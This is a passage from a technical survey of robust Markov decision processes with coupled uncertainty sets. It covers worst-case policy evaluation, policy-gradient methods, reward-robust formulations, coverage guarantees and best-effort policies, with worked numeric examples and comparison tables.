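The worst choice is e₁ = 0.08 and e₂ = 0.06, which adds 0.5. Each error is proportional to the number of visits times the difference between the outcomes. Without the link between the errors, nature could raise both probabilities by 0.1 and add 0.7. If the limit were on the sum, e₁ + e₂ ≤ 0.1, nature would put the whole error at A and add 0.4.

When the system returns to the same states, errors also change how often it visits them. For example, suppose the earlier machine, which earns 1 per period only while it works, can now be repaired with probability 0.5 per period. A working machine keeps working with probability 0.9, and γ = 0.9. Starting from a working machine, the value is 8.59. Nature can lower the two probabilities by e₁ and e₂, under the same limit as before. The worst case is e₁ ≈ 0.095 and e₂ ≈ 0.032, which reduces the value to 7.48.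 The rectangular extension would reduce it to 7.19.

Under the nominal model, the machine is working for about six times as many discounted periods as it is broken, but nature assigns only about three times as much of its allowance to the working state as to the broken one. More breakdowns keep the machine in the broken state for longer, so slower repairs do more harm. At the optimum, nature divides the allowance in the same ratio as the discounted visits to the two states under the worst model, 7.48 to 2.52.

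If n states matter equally, the worst-case loss over a box is about √n times the loss over the L2 ball that fits inside it, so about ten times for 100 states. Comparing the volumes of the two sets exaggerates the effect on the guarantee in high dimensions, because the ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten.

### A formula for the worst model

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derived a formula for the worst-case value of a fixed stationary policy over such a ball. They divide β into allowances b(s, a), one for each state-action pair. For a fixed division, the uncertainty set is state-action-rectangular. The ball is the union of these sets over all nonnegative b with ‖b‖ₚ ≤ β, so the worst case over the ball can be found by taking the worst model for each division and then the worst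 division.

Rewards depend only on the current state and action here, so, as with shared factors, the same direction of change is best for nature in every row. The worst model therefore has the form

P(s′ | s, a) = P̂(s′ | s, a) − b(s, a) k(s′),

where the entries of k sum to zero and ‖k‖ₚ ≤ 1. Nature takes probability from states where k is positive and gives it to states where k is negative.

A standard formula for matrix inverses, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the exact effect of such a change. The policy loses

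γ [Σ d(s, a) b(s, a)] [Σ k(s′) v(s′)] / (1 + γ Σ k(s′) w(s′)).

Here d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, v is the policy's value function, and w(s′) is the discounted total of the allowances b that the system meets starting from s′. All three come from the nominal model. The worst-case value is the nominal value minus the largest loss over b and k.

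The numerator is large when nature puts its allowance on frequent state-action pairs and steers the system away from valuable states. The denominator is small when nature also steers the system towards states where it has a large allowance. In the machine example, b is about 0.134 for the working state and 0.045 for the broken one, and the formula gives the loss of 1.11 found above.

Kumar and colleagues call their result a dual formulation because it expresses the problem of maximizing worst-case value over policies in terms of discounted visits. The set of visit frequencies is convex in an ordinary MDP but appears not to be in the robust problem, so the formula can be used to evaluate policies but not to find the best one directly.

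### Computing the loss

For the L1 norm, the formula gives an exact and fast method. With k fixed, the loss is a ratio of two linear functions of b, so it is largest when all the allowed error is in one state-action pair. By the same argument, the most damaging k moves probability from one next state to one other. The worst model therefore differs from the nominal one by a single shift of β/2 in one row. With 128 states and 8 actions, there are about 16.6 million such shifts, and each takes only a few arithmetic operations to evaluate after one matrix inversion. Wang and Si also credit Kumar and colleagues with a polynomial-time method for the L1 case.

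For other norms, Kumar and colleagues use binary search:

1. Start with an interval that contains the largest loss, from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the midpoint λ and test whether some b and k give a loss above λ.
3. Keep the upper half of the interval if they do, and the lower half otherwise.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough.

With γ = 0.9, 14 rounds reduce the error below 0.001. Step 2 is the difficult part. For the L2 norm, it requires the maximum of ‖Ab‖₂ over nonnegative b with ‖b‖₂ ≤ β, where A is a matrix that depends on λ and the nominal model. Finding this maximum is NP-hard for general matrices. If b could have negative entries, the maximum would be β times the largest singular value of A, which is easy to compute.

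Kumar and colleagues approximate the maximum by computing the eigenvectors of AᵀA, setting their negative entries to zero and keeping the most promising vector. The result is always at least 71% of the true maximum. Each round takes on the order of |S|³|A|³ operations.

On random matrices with up to 1,000 rows, this approximation came within 7% of a general-purpose optimizer. At 1,000 rows, it took 0.17 seconds and the optimizer took 314 seconds. In tests of the full method with up to 128 states and 8 actions, the binary search did far better than randomly sampling models for the same amount of time. The general-purpose optimizer, applied directly to the loss formula, gave slightly larger losses on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution.

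The approximation can miss the worst b but never overstates the maximum, so the method may understate the loss and report a guarantee that is too high. A planner who needs a safe bound can use the singular value in step 2 instead, because the search can then err only by overstating the loss.

The formula also requires β to be small enough that no model in the ball has a negative probability. This excludes nominal models with impossible transitions, and most applications have such transitions. If the analyst forbids changes to those entries, the possible next states differ between rows, so nature can no longer use one direction k for all of them. The requirement is strict even without impossible transitions. One of Kumar and colleagues' tests uses β = 0.1 with 100 states, where the average probability in a row is 0.01. The computed value is still correct if the worst table found has no negative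 entries, which is easy to check.

### How this fits with NP-hardness

Evaluating a fixed policy over a general coupled set is NP-hard, even when the set is a convex polytope. The proof encodes an integer program in the many linear constraints that define the set. Kumar and colleagues observe that a ball has only one joint constraint and the integer programs it could encode are easy to solve by sorting.

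The known proof therefore doesn't apply to balls, but some balls may still be hard. The L1 case is easy by the argument above. For L2, the binary search relies on a subproblem with no known efficient exact solution. Exact answers can be hard to compute even without coupling. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi and Montaseri, 2026) proves hardness results for state-action-rectangular sets under some Lp norms, while L1 and L∞ have fast exact algorithms. Robust value iteration still gives good approximations for those rectangular sets.

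### Policy gradients for arbitrary coupled sets

For uncertainty sets that are not balls, Li and colleagues alternate between searching for a model under which the current policy earns a low reward and improving the policy against that model.

1. Start with the policy that chooses all actions with equal probability.
2. Search U for a model under which the current policy's value is within ε of its worst case.
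3. Change the action probabilities by a small step in the direction that most increases the policy's value under this model, then adjust them so that they are again valid probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Step 2 is hard because the value isn't a convex function of the model, so a search that always moves downhill can stop at a model that is only locally the worst. Suppose a delivery fails if the wind has the same direction on two days, and the wind is northerly each day with an unknown probability θ between 0.3 and 0.6. The chance of failure is θ² + (1 − θ)², which is 0.58 at θ = 0.3, 0.50 at θ = 0.5 and 0.52 at θ = 0.6. A search that starts at 0.55 moves to 0.6 and reports a worst-case success rate of 0.48, but the true rate is 0.42. An incomplete search can therefore overestimate the worst-case value, which is more dangerous than the rectangular extension's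 tendency to underestimate it.

Li and colleagues propose two searches. One, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each gradient step, which lets the search escape local optima. For a convex, compact set of parameters, it comes within ε of the worst case in expectation, but the number of steps needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters.

Their other search is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It replaces the value by a linear approximation around the current model, finds the model in U that is worst for the approximation, and moves part of the way there. With rewards between 0 and 1, it stops within 8γ²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) steps. That is 6.5 billion for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, though the experiments needed far fewer. Its error is at most

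C (2ε + δ),

where C is the largest ratio between the visits to a state under two models in the state-rectangular extension, and δ measures how much more harm nature could do, according to the linear approximation, without the links between states. The bound requires that the system can get from every state to every other under all models in the extension.

For a state-rectangular set, δ is zero and the search finds the true worst case. For a coupled set, the error bound stays above zero however long the search runs, and it can be much larger than the actual error. In the depot example, δ is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, even though the cost is linear and the search would find the exact worst case.

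### Whether the best policy is found

Li and colleagues state that their method finds a policy within ε of the best stationary policy in a number of policy steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many steps. They assume that every state can be reached from every other under all policies and models, and that each search for the worst model is accurate enough. But their proof of global optimality has a gap, and the claim fails for some coupled uncertainty sets.

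In an ordinary MDP where every policy visits all states, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. A small example shows that this property, called gradient dominance, can fail in a robust MDP when several models tie as the worst case for a policy.

One run in ten starts in state B and the rest start in state A. In A, the planner can stop and earn 0.8 or continue. In B, the planner chooses between two actions. There are two possible models:

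- Under model 1, continuing from A leads to B, where the first action earns 1 and the second earns nothing.
- Under model 2, continuing from A earns 1 immediately. In B, the first action earns nothing and the second earns 1.

Without discounting, a planner who always stops in A and picks either action in B with equal probability earns 0.77 under both models. Near this policy, continuing from A with a small probability loses more reward under model 1 than it gains under model 2, and changing the probabilities in B only transfers reward from one model to the other. No small change therefore improves the worst case. But a planner who always continues from A and picks the first action in B with probability 10/11 earns 0.909 under both models.

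At the inferior policy, the gradients under the two models point in opposite directions, and a weighted combination of them leaves no direction of improvement. Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the gradient under a single worst model leaves no direction of improvement. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also concludes that gradient dominance fails for robust MDPs in general, although it can be proved for convex, compact state-rectangular sets. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) studies counterexamples to gradient dominance and conditions under which it holds.

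The 1/ε⁴ result still shows only that the method finds a policy that small changes can hardly improve. A planner can run the method from several starting policies and keep the best policy found, but that policy may not be the best possible.

The same problem affects later work that builds on such guarantees. Kumar and colleagues combine their binary search with policy-gradient steps and report a total of about 1/ε⁸ iterations, because the search must become more accurate with every policy step. For this count, they rely on an earlier global convergence theorem and assume the L2 subproblem is solved exactly. Wang and Si mention more recent gradient methods for coupled sets, including some for long-run average rewards.

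### Tests of the gradient methods

Li and colleagues compared the two searches on a grid of 25 cells with four actions and an ellipsoidal uncertainty set with 2,400 parameters. For small sets, the noisy search found worse models than the Frank–Wolfe search, which suggests that the Frank–Wolfe search got stuck. On grids of only four cells, the difference reached 80%. The noisy search was also faster, taking about 5 to 7 minutes while the Frank–Wolfe search took 8 to 33. On larger problems with state-rectangular sets, the Frank–Wolfe search took 19 minutes for 400 states and 10 actions, while an earlier gradient method took 89.

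They then tested the full method on a machine with ten states, two actions and 25 unknown parameters. They estimated the model from a simulated history, built a joint confidence region and measured the resulting policy's cost under the true model. They compared the method with an approximation that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem published in 2013. In earlier tests on this machine, the policies for the state-rectangular and state-action-rectangular extensions cost up to 30% and 60% more, respectively, than the policy from that approximation.

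The table gives the range of costs over four confidence levels from 80% to 99%. With full knowledge of the model, the lowest possible cost is 5.98.

| Length of history | Policy-gradient method | 2013 approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.48–8.40 | 13.44–19.29 |
| 1,000 | 6.27–6.96 | 8.45–10.60 |
| 2,500 | 6.08–6.36 | 6.55–8.47 |
| 5,000 | 6.23–6.49 | 6.50–6.64 |

The new method did better in every case and took about half as long, 179 seconds on average. With only five unknown parameters, both methods came close to the lowest possible cost.

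The results support using the joint set to plan from little data, but they don't test the worst-case guarantee. Each search for the worst model used only 50 noisy steps, far too few for the theorem to apply. The comparison measures cost under one true model and leaves out the nominal policy, so it doesn't show how much of the performance comes from robustness.

### Uncertain rewards with known transitions

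As with deviation budgets, the problem is much easier if only the rewards are uncertain. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the whole reward table R lies within distance α of a nominal table R₀. A policy's return is Σ d(s, a) R(s, a), where d(s, a) measures how often the policy takes action a in state s. This return is linear in the rewards, and changing the rewards doesn't change d.

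For an L2 ball, write R = R₀ − Δ with ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ α. Nature maximizes the loss Σ d(s, a) Δ(s, a). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this loss is at most α‖d‖₂, and nature reaches the limit by choosing Δ = αd/‖d‖₂. The worst-case return is therefore

Σ d(s, a) R₀(s, a) − α‖d‖₂.

Nature cuts rewards most at the state-action pairs the policy visits most often. The discounted visits always sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the penalty ‖d‖₂ is smallest when the policy spreads its visits evenly and largest when it repeats a single state-action pair.

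Suppose there is one state with two actions, which earn 1 and 0.9 per period, and α = 0.5. Always choosing the better action guarantees 0.5 per period. Choosing it with probability 4/7 guarantees

4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 5/7 = 0.6.

In the worst case, the rewards for the two actions fall by 0.4 and 0.3, from 1 and 0.9 to 0.6 each. If each reward could fall by 0.5 independently, no policy could guarantee more than 0.5.

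Other norms give different penalties. With an L1 ball, the worst case lowers only the reward of the state-action pair the policy visits most, so the penalty is α times the visits to that pair. With an L∞ ball, the worst case lowers every reward by α whatever the policy, so the nominal policy remains optimal.

Gadot and colleagues prove that for every convex, compact set of rewards, some stationary policy is optimal, and the planner could guarantee no more by knowing the rewards before choosing a policy. Learning the rewards during the run therefore can't improve the guarantee. When the rewards lie in an L2 ball or a budget limits their deviations, the planner's problem is convex in the visits, so convex optimization finds the best policy.

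For problems too large for this, they use a policy-gradient method and prove that it converges. The method can work with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The program estimates how often the current policy visits each state-action pair, subtracts the corresponding penalty from the rewards and updates the policy as usual. In their experiments, which included high-dimensional environments, the learned policies were robust and less conservative than those trained against rectangular reward uncertainty.

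Uncertain transitions lead to a similar penalty when β is small. The denominator in Kumar and colleagues' formula is then close to 1, so for an L2 ball the loss is about γβ‖d‖₂ times the spread of the next-state values, defined as the square root of the sum of their squared deviations from the mean. Spreading visits evenly again reduces the loss, as does making the states more equal in value. In the machine example, this approximation gives a loss of 1.22, compared with the exact 1.11.

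The table compares the methods. The first four only evaluate a given policy.

| Method | Set allowed | Policies | Guarantee | Cost | Largest problem tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every single shift | Small L1 ball | Fixed stationary | Exact | About \|S\|³\|A\| operations | Not reported |
| Binary search (Kumar and colleagues) | Small L2 ball | Fixed stationary | May understate the loss | About \|S\|³\|A\|³ log(1/ε) operations | 128 states, 8 actions |
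| Noisy gradient search (Li and colleagues) | Convex and compact | Fixed stationary | Within ε of the worst case in expectation | Exponential in the number of parameters | 25 states, 4 actions |
| Frank–Wolfe search (Li and colleagues) | Convex and compact | Fixed stationary | Error at most C(2ε + δ) | About 1/ε² steps | 25 states if coupled, 400 if rectangular |
| Policy gradient with noisy search (Li and colleagues) | Convex and compact | Best stationary policy sought | Small changes can hardly improve the policy | About 1/ε⁴ policy steps, each with a search | 10 states, 2 actions |
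| Visit-frequency penalty (Gadot and colleagues) | L2 ball of rewards, known transitions | Stationary, optimal among all policies | Best policy | One convex program | High-dimensional environments, by policy gradient |

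## What the guarantee costs and when it holds

The methods described so far take the uncertainty set as given, but in practice the analyst has to build it from data. A larger set makes the guarantee more reliable but lowers the guaranteed value.

### The coverage guarantee

Let P* be the true model, and suppose the analyst builds the set U so that it contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever P* lies in U, every policy π satisfies

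R(π, P*) ≥ min over P in U of R(π, P),

because P* is one of the models in the minimum. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true expected return is at least its worst-case value.

The inequality holds for all policies at once, so the planner can use the data to pick the policy with the best worst case and still rely on that worst-case value. The same isn't true of a nominal estimate, because the policy that looks best is often one whose value the data overstate. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of U, so it applies to both coupled and rectangular sets. However, the computed worst-case value must be no higher than the true minimum, and an incomplete search over a coupled set can return a value that is too high.

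The guarantee applies to the expected return, so a single run can still turn out worse. Petrik and Russell (2019) point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that the probability 1 − δ can mean two things. In frequentist statistics, the true model is fixed, and the set contains it for a fraction 1 − δ of possible datasets. Bayesian statistics treats the model as random, and 1 − δ is the posterior probability that it lies in the set, given the observed data and the analyst's prior beliefs.

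### When the true model lies outside the set

A near miss does limited damage. Suppose P* is not in U, but some model P̃ in U has next-state distributions within L1 distance ε of the true ones for every state and action. The policy's value under P̃ is at least its worst-case value, so the shortfall is at most the difference between its values under P̃ and P*. For rewards between 0 and 1, a classic result called the simulation lemma bounds this difference by

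γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

An L1 error of ε moves at most ε/2 of the probability between next states, whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). One period's error therefore causes a loss of at most γε/(2(1 − γ)), and adding up the losses over all periods divides this bound by 1 − γ again. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the total loss is at most 4.5, where the highest possible return is 10.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this calculation counts some errors more than once. In each period, the two models agree on at least 1 − ε/2 of the probability, so after t periods their state distributions still overlap by at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. Only the rest can cause a loss. Summing over periods gives

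1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

which is 3.1 in the same example. No smaller bound is possible. If the model in U describes a machine that earns 1 forever, but the real machine breaks down for good with probability 0.05 per period, the values are 10 and 6.9.

Even the exact bound is large when the discount factor γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a shortfall of 83 out of 100, while the classic formula gives 495. To keep the shortfall below 1 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, every next-state distribution has to be within about 0.025 of the true one.

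### What robustness costs

The robust policy has a lower return than the nominal policy under the nominal model, but a higher worst-case value over the uncertainty set. Both differences depend on the size of the set.

The earlier problem with uncertain rewards shows the pattern. One state has two actions with nominal rewards of 1 and 0.9 per period, and the pair of true rewards lies within Euclidean distance α of the nominal pair. The table shows how the robust policy changes as α grows.

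| α | Share of the better action | Nominal return | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, nominal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0.969 | 0.818 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 54% | 0.954 | 0.245 | 0.000 |

Up to α = 0.1, the nominal policy is also the robust one, so robustness brings no loss or gain. Above that, the loss rises quickly but never exceeds 0.05, the loss from an even split, while the gain keeps growing.

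The tradeoff varies across problems. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example in which robustness sacrifices almost no nominal performance. One action is optimal in the nominal model but does badly after a small change in the transition probabilities. The other is within ε of optimal in the nominal model and optimal after the change. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that even with only two possible models, the nominal policy's worst case can fall short of the robust policy's by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest possible return. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's machine experiment, by contrast, the gain over the state-rectangular set rose only from 0.2 to 1.2 as the set grew, and the loss at the largest size was 2.2.

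### Computing the whole trade-off

A planner who doesn't want to commit to one set size can look at all the possible compromises. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), maximize the weighted sum

λ × (nominal return) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case return)

for every weight λ from 0 to 1. The resulting policies trace out the Pareto-efficient compromises, those where neither return can increase without a decrease in the other.

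If only the rewards are uncertain, one run of parametric linear programming finds the whole curve. The nominal return is linear in the policy's discounted visits to each state-action pair. When each state's rewards lie in a polytope, linear-programming duality turns the worst-case return into a linear objective with extra variables and constraints. Changing λ then changes only the objective, not the feasible region. The algorithm starts at the best corner of that region for λ = 0 and moves from one corner to the next as λ increases. It ends after finitely many steps, usually quickly, although the number of steps can be exponential in theory. Xu and Mannor cover finite horizons, discounted rewards and a class of average-reward problems.

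They assume that rewards in different states are independent, but the duality step also works for a single polytope that couples them when the rewards are discounted and nature fixes them in advance. For uncertain rewards, putting weight λ on the nominal return is the same as shrinking the whole set towards the nominal rewards by a factor of 1 − λ. The policy for α = 0.5 in the table above is therefore also the one that gives equal weight to both returns when α = 1.

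Xu and Mannor tried the method on a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it wears out. The nominal policy costs 16.79 in normal conditions and 29.28 in the worst case. The fully robust policy costs 18.76 in normal conditions, about 12% more, and 25.68 in the worst case, about 12% less. The tradeoff curve between the two policies is convex, so a planner who accepts half of the extra cost in normal conditions gets at least half of the worst-case saving.

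They then simulated each policy 300 times with running costs drawn at random from the uncertain ranges. Policies close to the nominal one had the lowest average cost but did worse on measures that penalize high costs more heavily, even though the nominal costs were exactly right on average.

Uncertain transitions make the problem much harder, because the best compromise between nominal and worst-case performance may depend on the past. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the planner chooses between a safe action that earns 5 and a risky one that earns 8 nominally and 4 in the worst case. The first route leads to this choice under both the nominal and the worst model, so with equal weights the risky action scores 8 + 4 = 12 and the safe one 5 + 5 = 10. The second route leads to it only under the worst model, because under the nominal model the system would instead have gone on to a reward of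 10. Only the worst-case rewards then matter, and the safe action is better, with 5 against 4. The best policy therefore has to remember the route, even though the uncertainty in this example is independent across states.

### How the shape of the set drives caution

When the errors in the transition probabilities are small, the error in a policy's return is roughly a weighted sum of them. A simple model is the sum of 100 independent errors, each with a standard normal distribution. This sum has a standard deviation of 10, so it is at least −16.4 with 95% probability. The bound a robust planner gets depends heavily on which uncertainty set it uses.

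| Set of possible errors | Lowest sum in the set | Chance that the set contains the true errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each error between −3.48 and 3.48 | −348 | About 95% |
| Ball of radius 11.15 | −112 | 95% |
| All errors with a sum of at least −16.4 | −16.4 | 95% |
| Ball of radius 1.645 | −16.4 | Practically zero |

Separate intervals are the rectangular choice. To cover all 100 errors at once, each interval has to be very wide, and the worst case then puts every error at its limit. The ball of radius 11.15 is a coupled set with the same coverage, and it cuts the bound by two thirds. The bound is still about seven times too cautious, because the true errors usually lie near the ball's surface but almost never in the direction that makes the sum worst.

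The last row shows that a set need not contain the truth to give a valid guarantee. The guarantee holds as long as the worst value in the set is no higher than the true value of the policy in use. For any fixed weighted sum of the errors, the small ball meets this condition with 95% probability, because the sum's lowest value over the ball is always 1.645 standard deviations below zero. Small intervals of ±0.1645 also give the right bound for the plain sum, but if only one error matters, they give −0.16 where the correct bound is −1.64.

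Conversely, a set can grow without making the planner more cautious. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (2023) extends a set in directions that don't raise the worst-case cost of a given decision. The larger set is more likely to contain the true distribution, but the bound on that decision's cost stays the same.

The small ball's guarantee holds for each fixed policy, not for all policies at once. A frequentist planner who picks the best-looking policy after seeing the data may pick one whose estimate is too high. If there are 1,000 candidates whose errors all have a standard deviation of 10, dividing the 5% risk among them gives a bound of −38.9. This bound holds for whichever candidate the planner picks and is still far better than −112. A Bayesian planner needs no such correction, because the posterior already takes the data into account, but the guarantee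 depends on how good the prior is.

### Bayesian sets that fit the value function

Petrik and Russell apply this idea to robust MDPs with state-action-rectangular sets. The usual confidence region, based on Hoeffding's inequality, allows an L1 error of

√( (2/n) ln(|S||A|2^|S|/δ) )

for a state-action pair with n observations. With 20 states, two actions, 100 observations per pair and δ = 0.05, this is 0.64, when the largest possible L1 distance is 2.

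The first improvement is to draw many models from the posterior and, for each state-action pair, find the smallest L1 ball around the average that contains a fraction 1 − δ/(|S||A|) of them. These balls are Bayesian credible regions. Together they still contain the true model with probability 1 − δ, so the guarantee still holds for every policy at once.

Their second method, RSVF, does not require the uncertainty set to contain the true transition model. It relies on a lemma that a policy's robust value is safe if, for each state and the action taken there, the lowest expected next-state value over the set is no higher than the expected value under the true model. This condition only has to hold for the value function that the robust planner ends up with, and RSVF searches for a set that meets it.

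1. Start with a list that contains one guess for the value function.
2. For each state-action pair and each value function on the list, use the posterior samples to find the expected next-state value that the true one exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(|S||A|).
3. Find the smallest L1 ball that contains, for each value function on the list, at least one distribution with an expected value no higher than this threshold.
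4. Solve the robust MDP for these balls.
5. If the balls are also safe for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

The procedure may never stop, in which case the planner can use credible regions for the remaining state-action pairs.

Petrik and Russell tested the methods on a single transition to five next states worth 1 to 5. They aimed for 95% confidence, so the true value should fall below the guarantee in about 5% of datasets. This never happened with Hoeffding or credible regions, so both were too conservative. With RSVF it happened about 5% of the time. In two full MDPs, RSVF gave tighter guarantees than the other methods, but none of the robust methods ever overstated the return. Petrik and Russell suggest that sets beyond the L1 and rectangular forms could make the guarantees less conservative.

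Later work adjusted the sets further. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) chooses the sizes of the credible regions to minimize performance loss, and *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) uses norms that give the next states different weights.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid building a set altogether. Their Bellman equation replaces nature's minimum with a low quantile of the posterior:

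v(s) = max over a of the δ/|S| quantile of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

where p is the random next-state distribution for s and a. The right-hand side is still a contraction, and with probability at least 1 − δ the solution is a lower bound on the policy's true value in every state.

In a small example, an action leads to three end states with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior averages for their probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. At 80% confidence, the credible region allows an L1 error of 0.277, so the probability of the bad outcome can be as high as 0.18. The guarantee is therefore 0.025, while the 20% quantile of the expected reward is 0.17. Lobo and colleagues also prove that with plenty of data, any credible region must extend further than necessary in some direction, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of states. For 101 states and 95% confidence,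 the factor is 6.8, the same as the ratio between the two balls in the table above.

They tested the method on models drawn from the posterior and measured the 5th percentile of expected returns.

| Method | River swimming | Inventory | Pest control, small version | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile equation (Lobo and colleagues) | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Weighted credible regions, L1 | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
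| Unweighted credible regions, L1 | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Hoeffding regions | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The quantile equation did clearly better than the credible regions on the pest-control problems. On river swimming, the differences between the two were within the margin of error. On the inventory problem, another baseline, a "soft-robust" method, did slightly better than the quantile equation, with 460.6.

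All these methods still treat state-action pairs separately and divide δ among the states or pairs. They show that much of the caution usually attributed to rectangular sets comes from requiring coverage. Lobo and colleagues add that existing coupled methods mostly rely on the same confidence and credible regions, so coupling alone doesn't remove this excess caution. Coupled sets still have a statistical advantage. According to Li and colleagues, sets that bound the relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) jointly across states give an optimal trade-off between the return the planner can expect from the data and the risk that the true return is lower.

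### When the assumed link is false

The other way to shrink an uncertainty set is to assume more about the true model. In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) studied sets of distributions estimated from corrupted data. They concluded that the well-known conservatism of these sets comes from the lack of parametric assumptions, not from planning for the worst case. A link between states is such an assumption, and if it is wrong, the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

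Consider a trip with two legs that both have to succeed, where a wind that helps on one leg hinders on the other. The legs succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the trip succeeds with probability at least 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the wind can turn between legs, both probabilities can be 0.2, and the trip's chance of success can be as low as 0.04. A planner relying on the 0.16 guarantee would then choose the trip over a safe alternative worth 0.1, although the guarantee is four times the actual worst case.

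The misspecification bound is little help here. The closest model that respects the link has p = 0.5, an L1 distance of 0.6 from the truth on each leg. Over two steps, the overlap between the models may fall to 0.7² = 0.49, so the bound allows a shortfall of 0.51, which is more than the guarantee itself.

More data can make the mistake worse. Suppose the true success probability is 0.2 on both legs, and the analyst estimates p by pooling equal amounts of data from each. The first leg's data give an estimate of p near 0.2 and the second leg's give one near 0.8, so the pooled estimate approaches 0.5. As the data accumulate, the confidence interval shrinks and the guarantee rises towards 0.25. With a separate estimate for each leg, the guarantee would have approached the correct value of 0.04.

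Deviation budgets have a similar weakness, because Mannor and colleagues' rule for choosing them assumes that deviations are independent. If they are, a budget of 11 is almost always enough in the earlier example of 100 steps with a 5% chance of a deviation at each. If bad weather instead arrives in spells of ten steps, with a 5% chance for each of the ten possible spells, the expected number of deviations is still five, but two spells exceed the budget. The chance of at least two is 8.6%.

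### Testing a link on data

Li and colleagues express links by writing the transition table as a function of a smaller set of parameters, for example by giving several transitions the same probability. Such a restriction has consequences that an analyst can test. The standard method is a likelihood-ratio test:

1. Fit the transition probabilities to the data with the link, and compute the log-likelihood.
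2. Fit them again without the link.
3. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and reject the link if the result is too large for a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the link removes parameters.

Suppose 45 of 100 attempts succeed on the first leg of the trip and 35 of 100 on the second. With the link, the best estimate of p is 0.55. The test statistic is 8.1, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the analyst should reject the link. If 9 and 7 of 20 attempts succeed instead, the proportions are the same, but the statistic is only 1.6 and the test doesn't reject the link. If the true probabilities were 0.45 and 0.35, a test with 20 attempts per leg would reject the false link only about a quarter of the time.

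A link that passes the test may therefore still be false, especially when data are scarce, which is also when the planner has most to gain from the link. Schnitzer and colleagues' check for an empty parameter region has the same weakness. The test also compares long-run frequencies, so it can't show whether the link holds on each trip. A wind that turns between legs half the time could give a success rate of 0.5 on both legs, which agrees exactly with p = 0.5. To detect this, the analyst has to compare the two legs of the same trip or look for changes in the probabilities over time.

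The analyst can loosen the link instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Under the link, the two success probabilities add up to 1. If the planner assumes only that they add up to at least c, and keeps the lower limit of 0.2 for each, the worst case is 0.2 × (c − 0.2). This equals 0.16 at c = 1 and falls steadily to 0.04 at c = 0.4, where the link has no effect. With the 200 attempts above, a 95% confidence interval for the sum runs from about 0.66 to 0.94, and setting c to the lower end gives a guarantee of about 0.09.

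A policy's worst-case value over the rectangular extension is also easy to compute, and it remains valid even if the link between states fails. The planner can risk being wrong about the link if that value is tolerable, but needs strong evidence for the link before relying on it if the value is disastrous.

### Better policies with the same guarantee

Several policies may share the best worst-case value but perform very differently under other models. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, propose a rule for choosing among them. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Their rule is to pick a policy that is both robust-optimal and best-effort, which does not lower the worst-case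 value.

In their example, a system starts in a state that earns nothing, and the goal is to reach a state that earns 1 per period. Action a₁ succeeds with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and action a₂ with probability 2ξ. From the rewarding state, the system falls back with probability 0.5 each period. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and neither action succeeds, so every policy is robust-optimal with a value of 0. But a₂ is better whenever ξ is above 0. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a₂ is worth 6.2 and a₁ is worth 4.5.

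Abate and colleagues prove that a robust-optimal best-effort policy always exists for state-rectangular sets. Their algorithm narrows down the candidates in stages.

1. Find all robust-optimal policies. If there is only one, it is best-effort.
2. Otherwise, keep those with the highest value under the most favourable model. If only one remains, it is best-effort.
3. If there is still a tie, compare how fast the value rises in each state as the transition probabilities move from the worst model towards the most favourable one, and keep the actions with the fastest rise.
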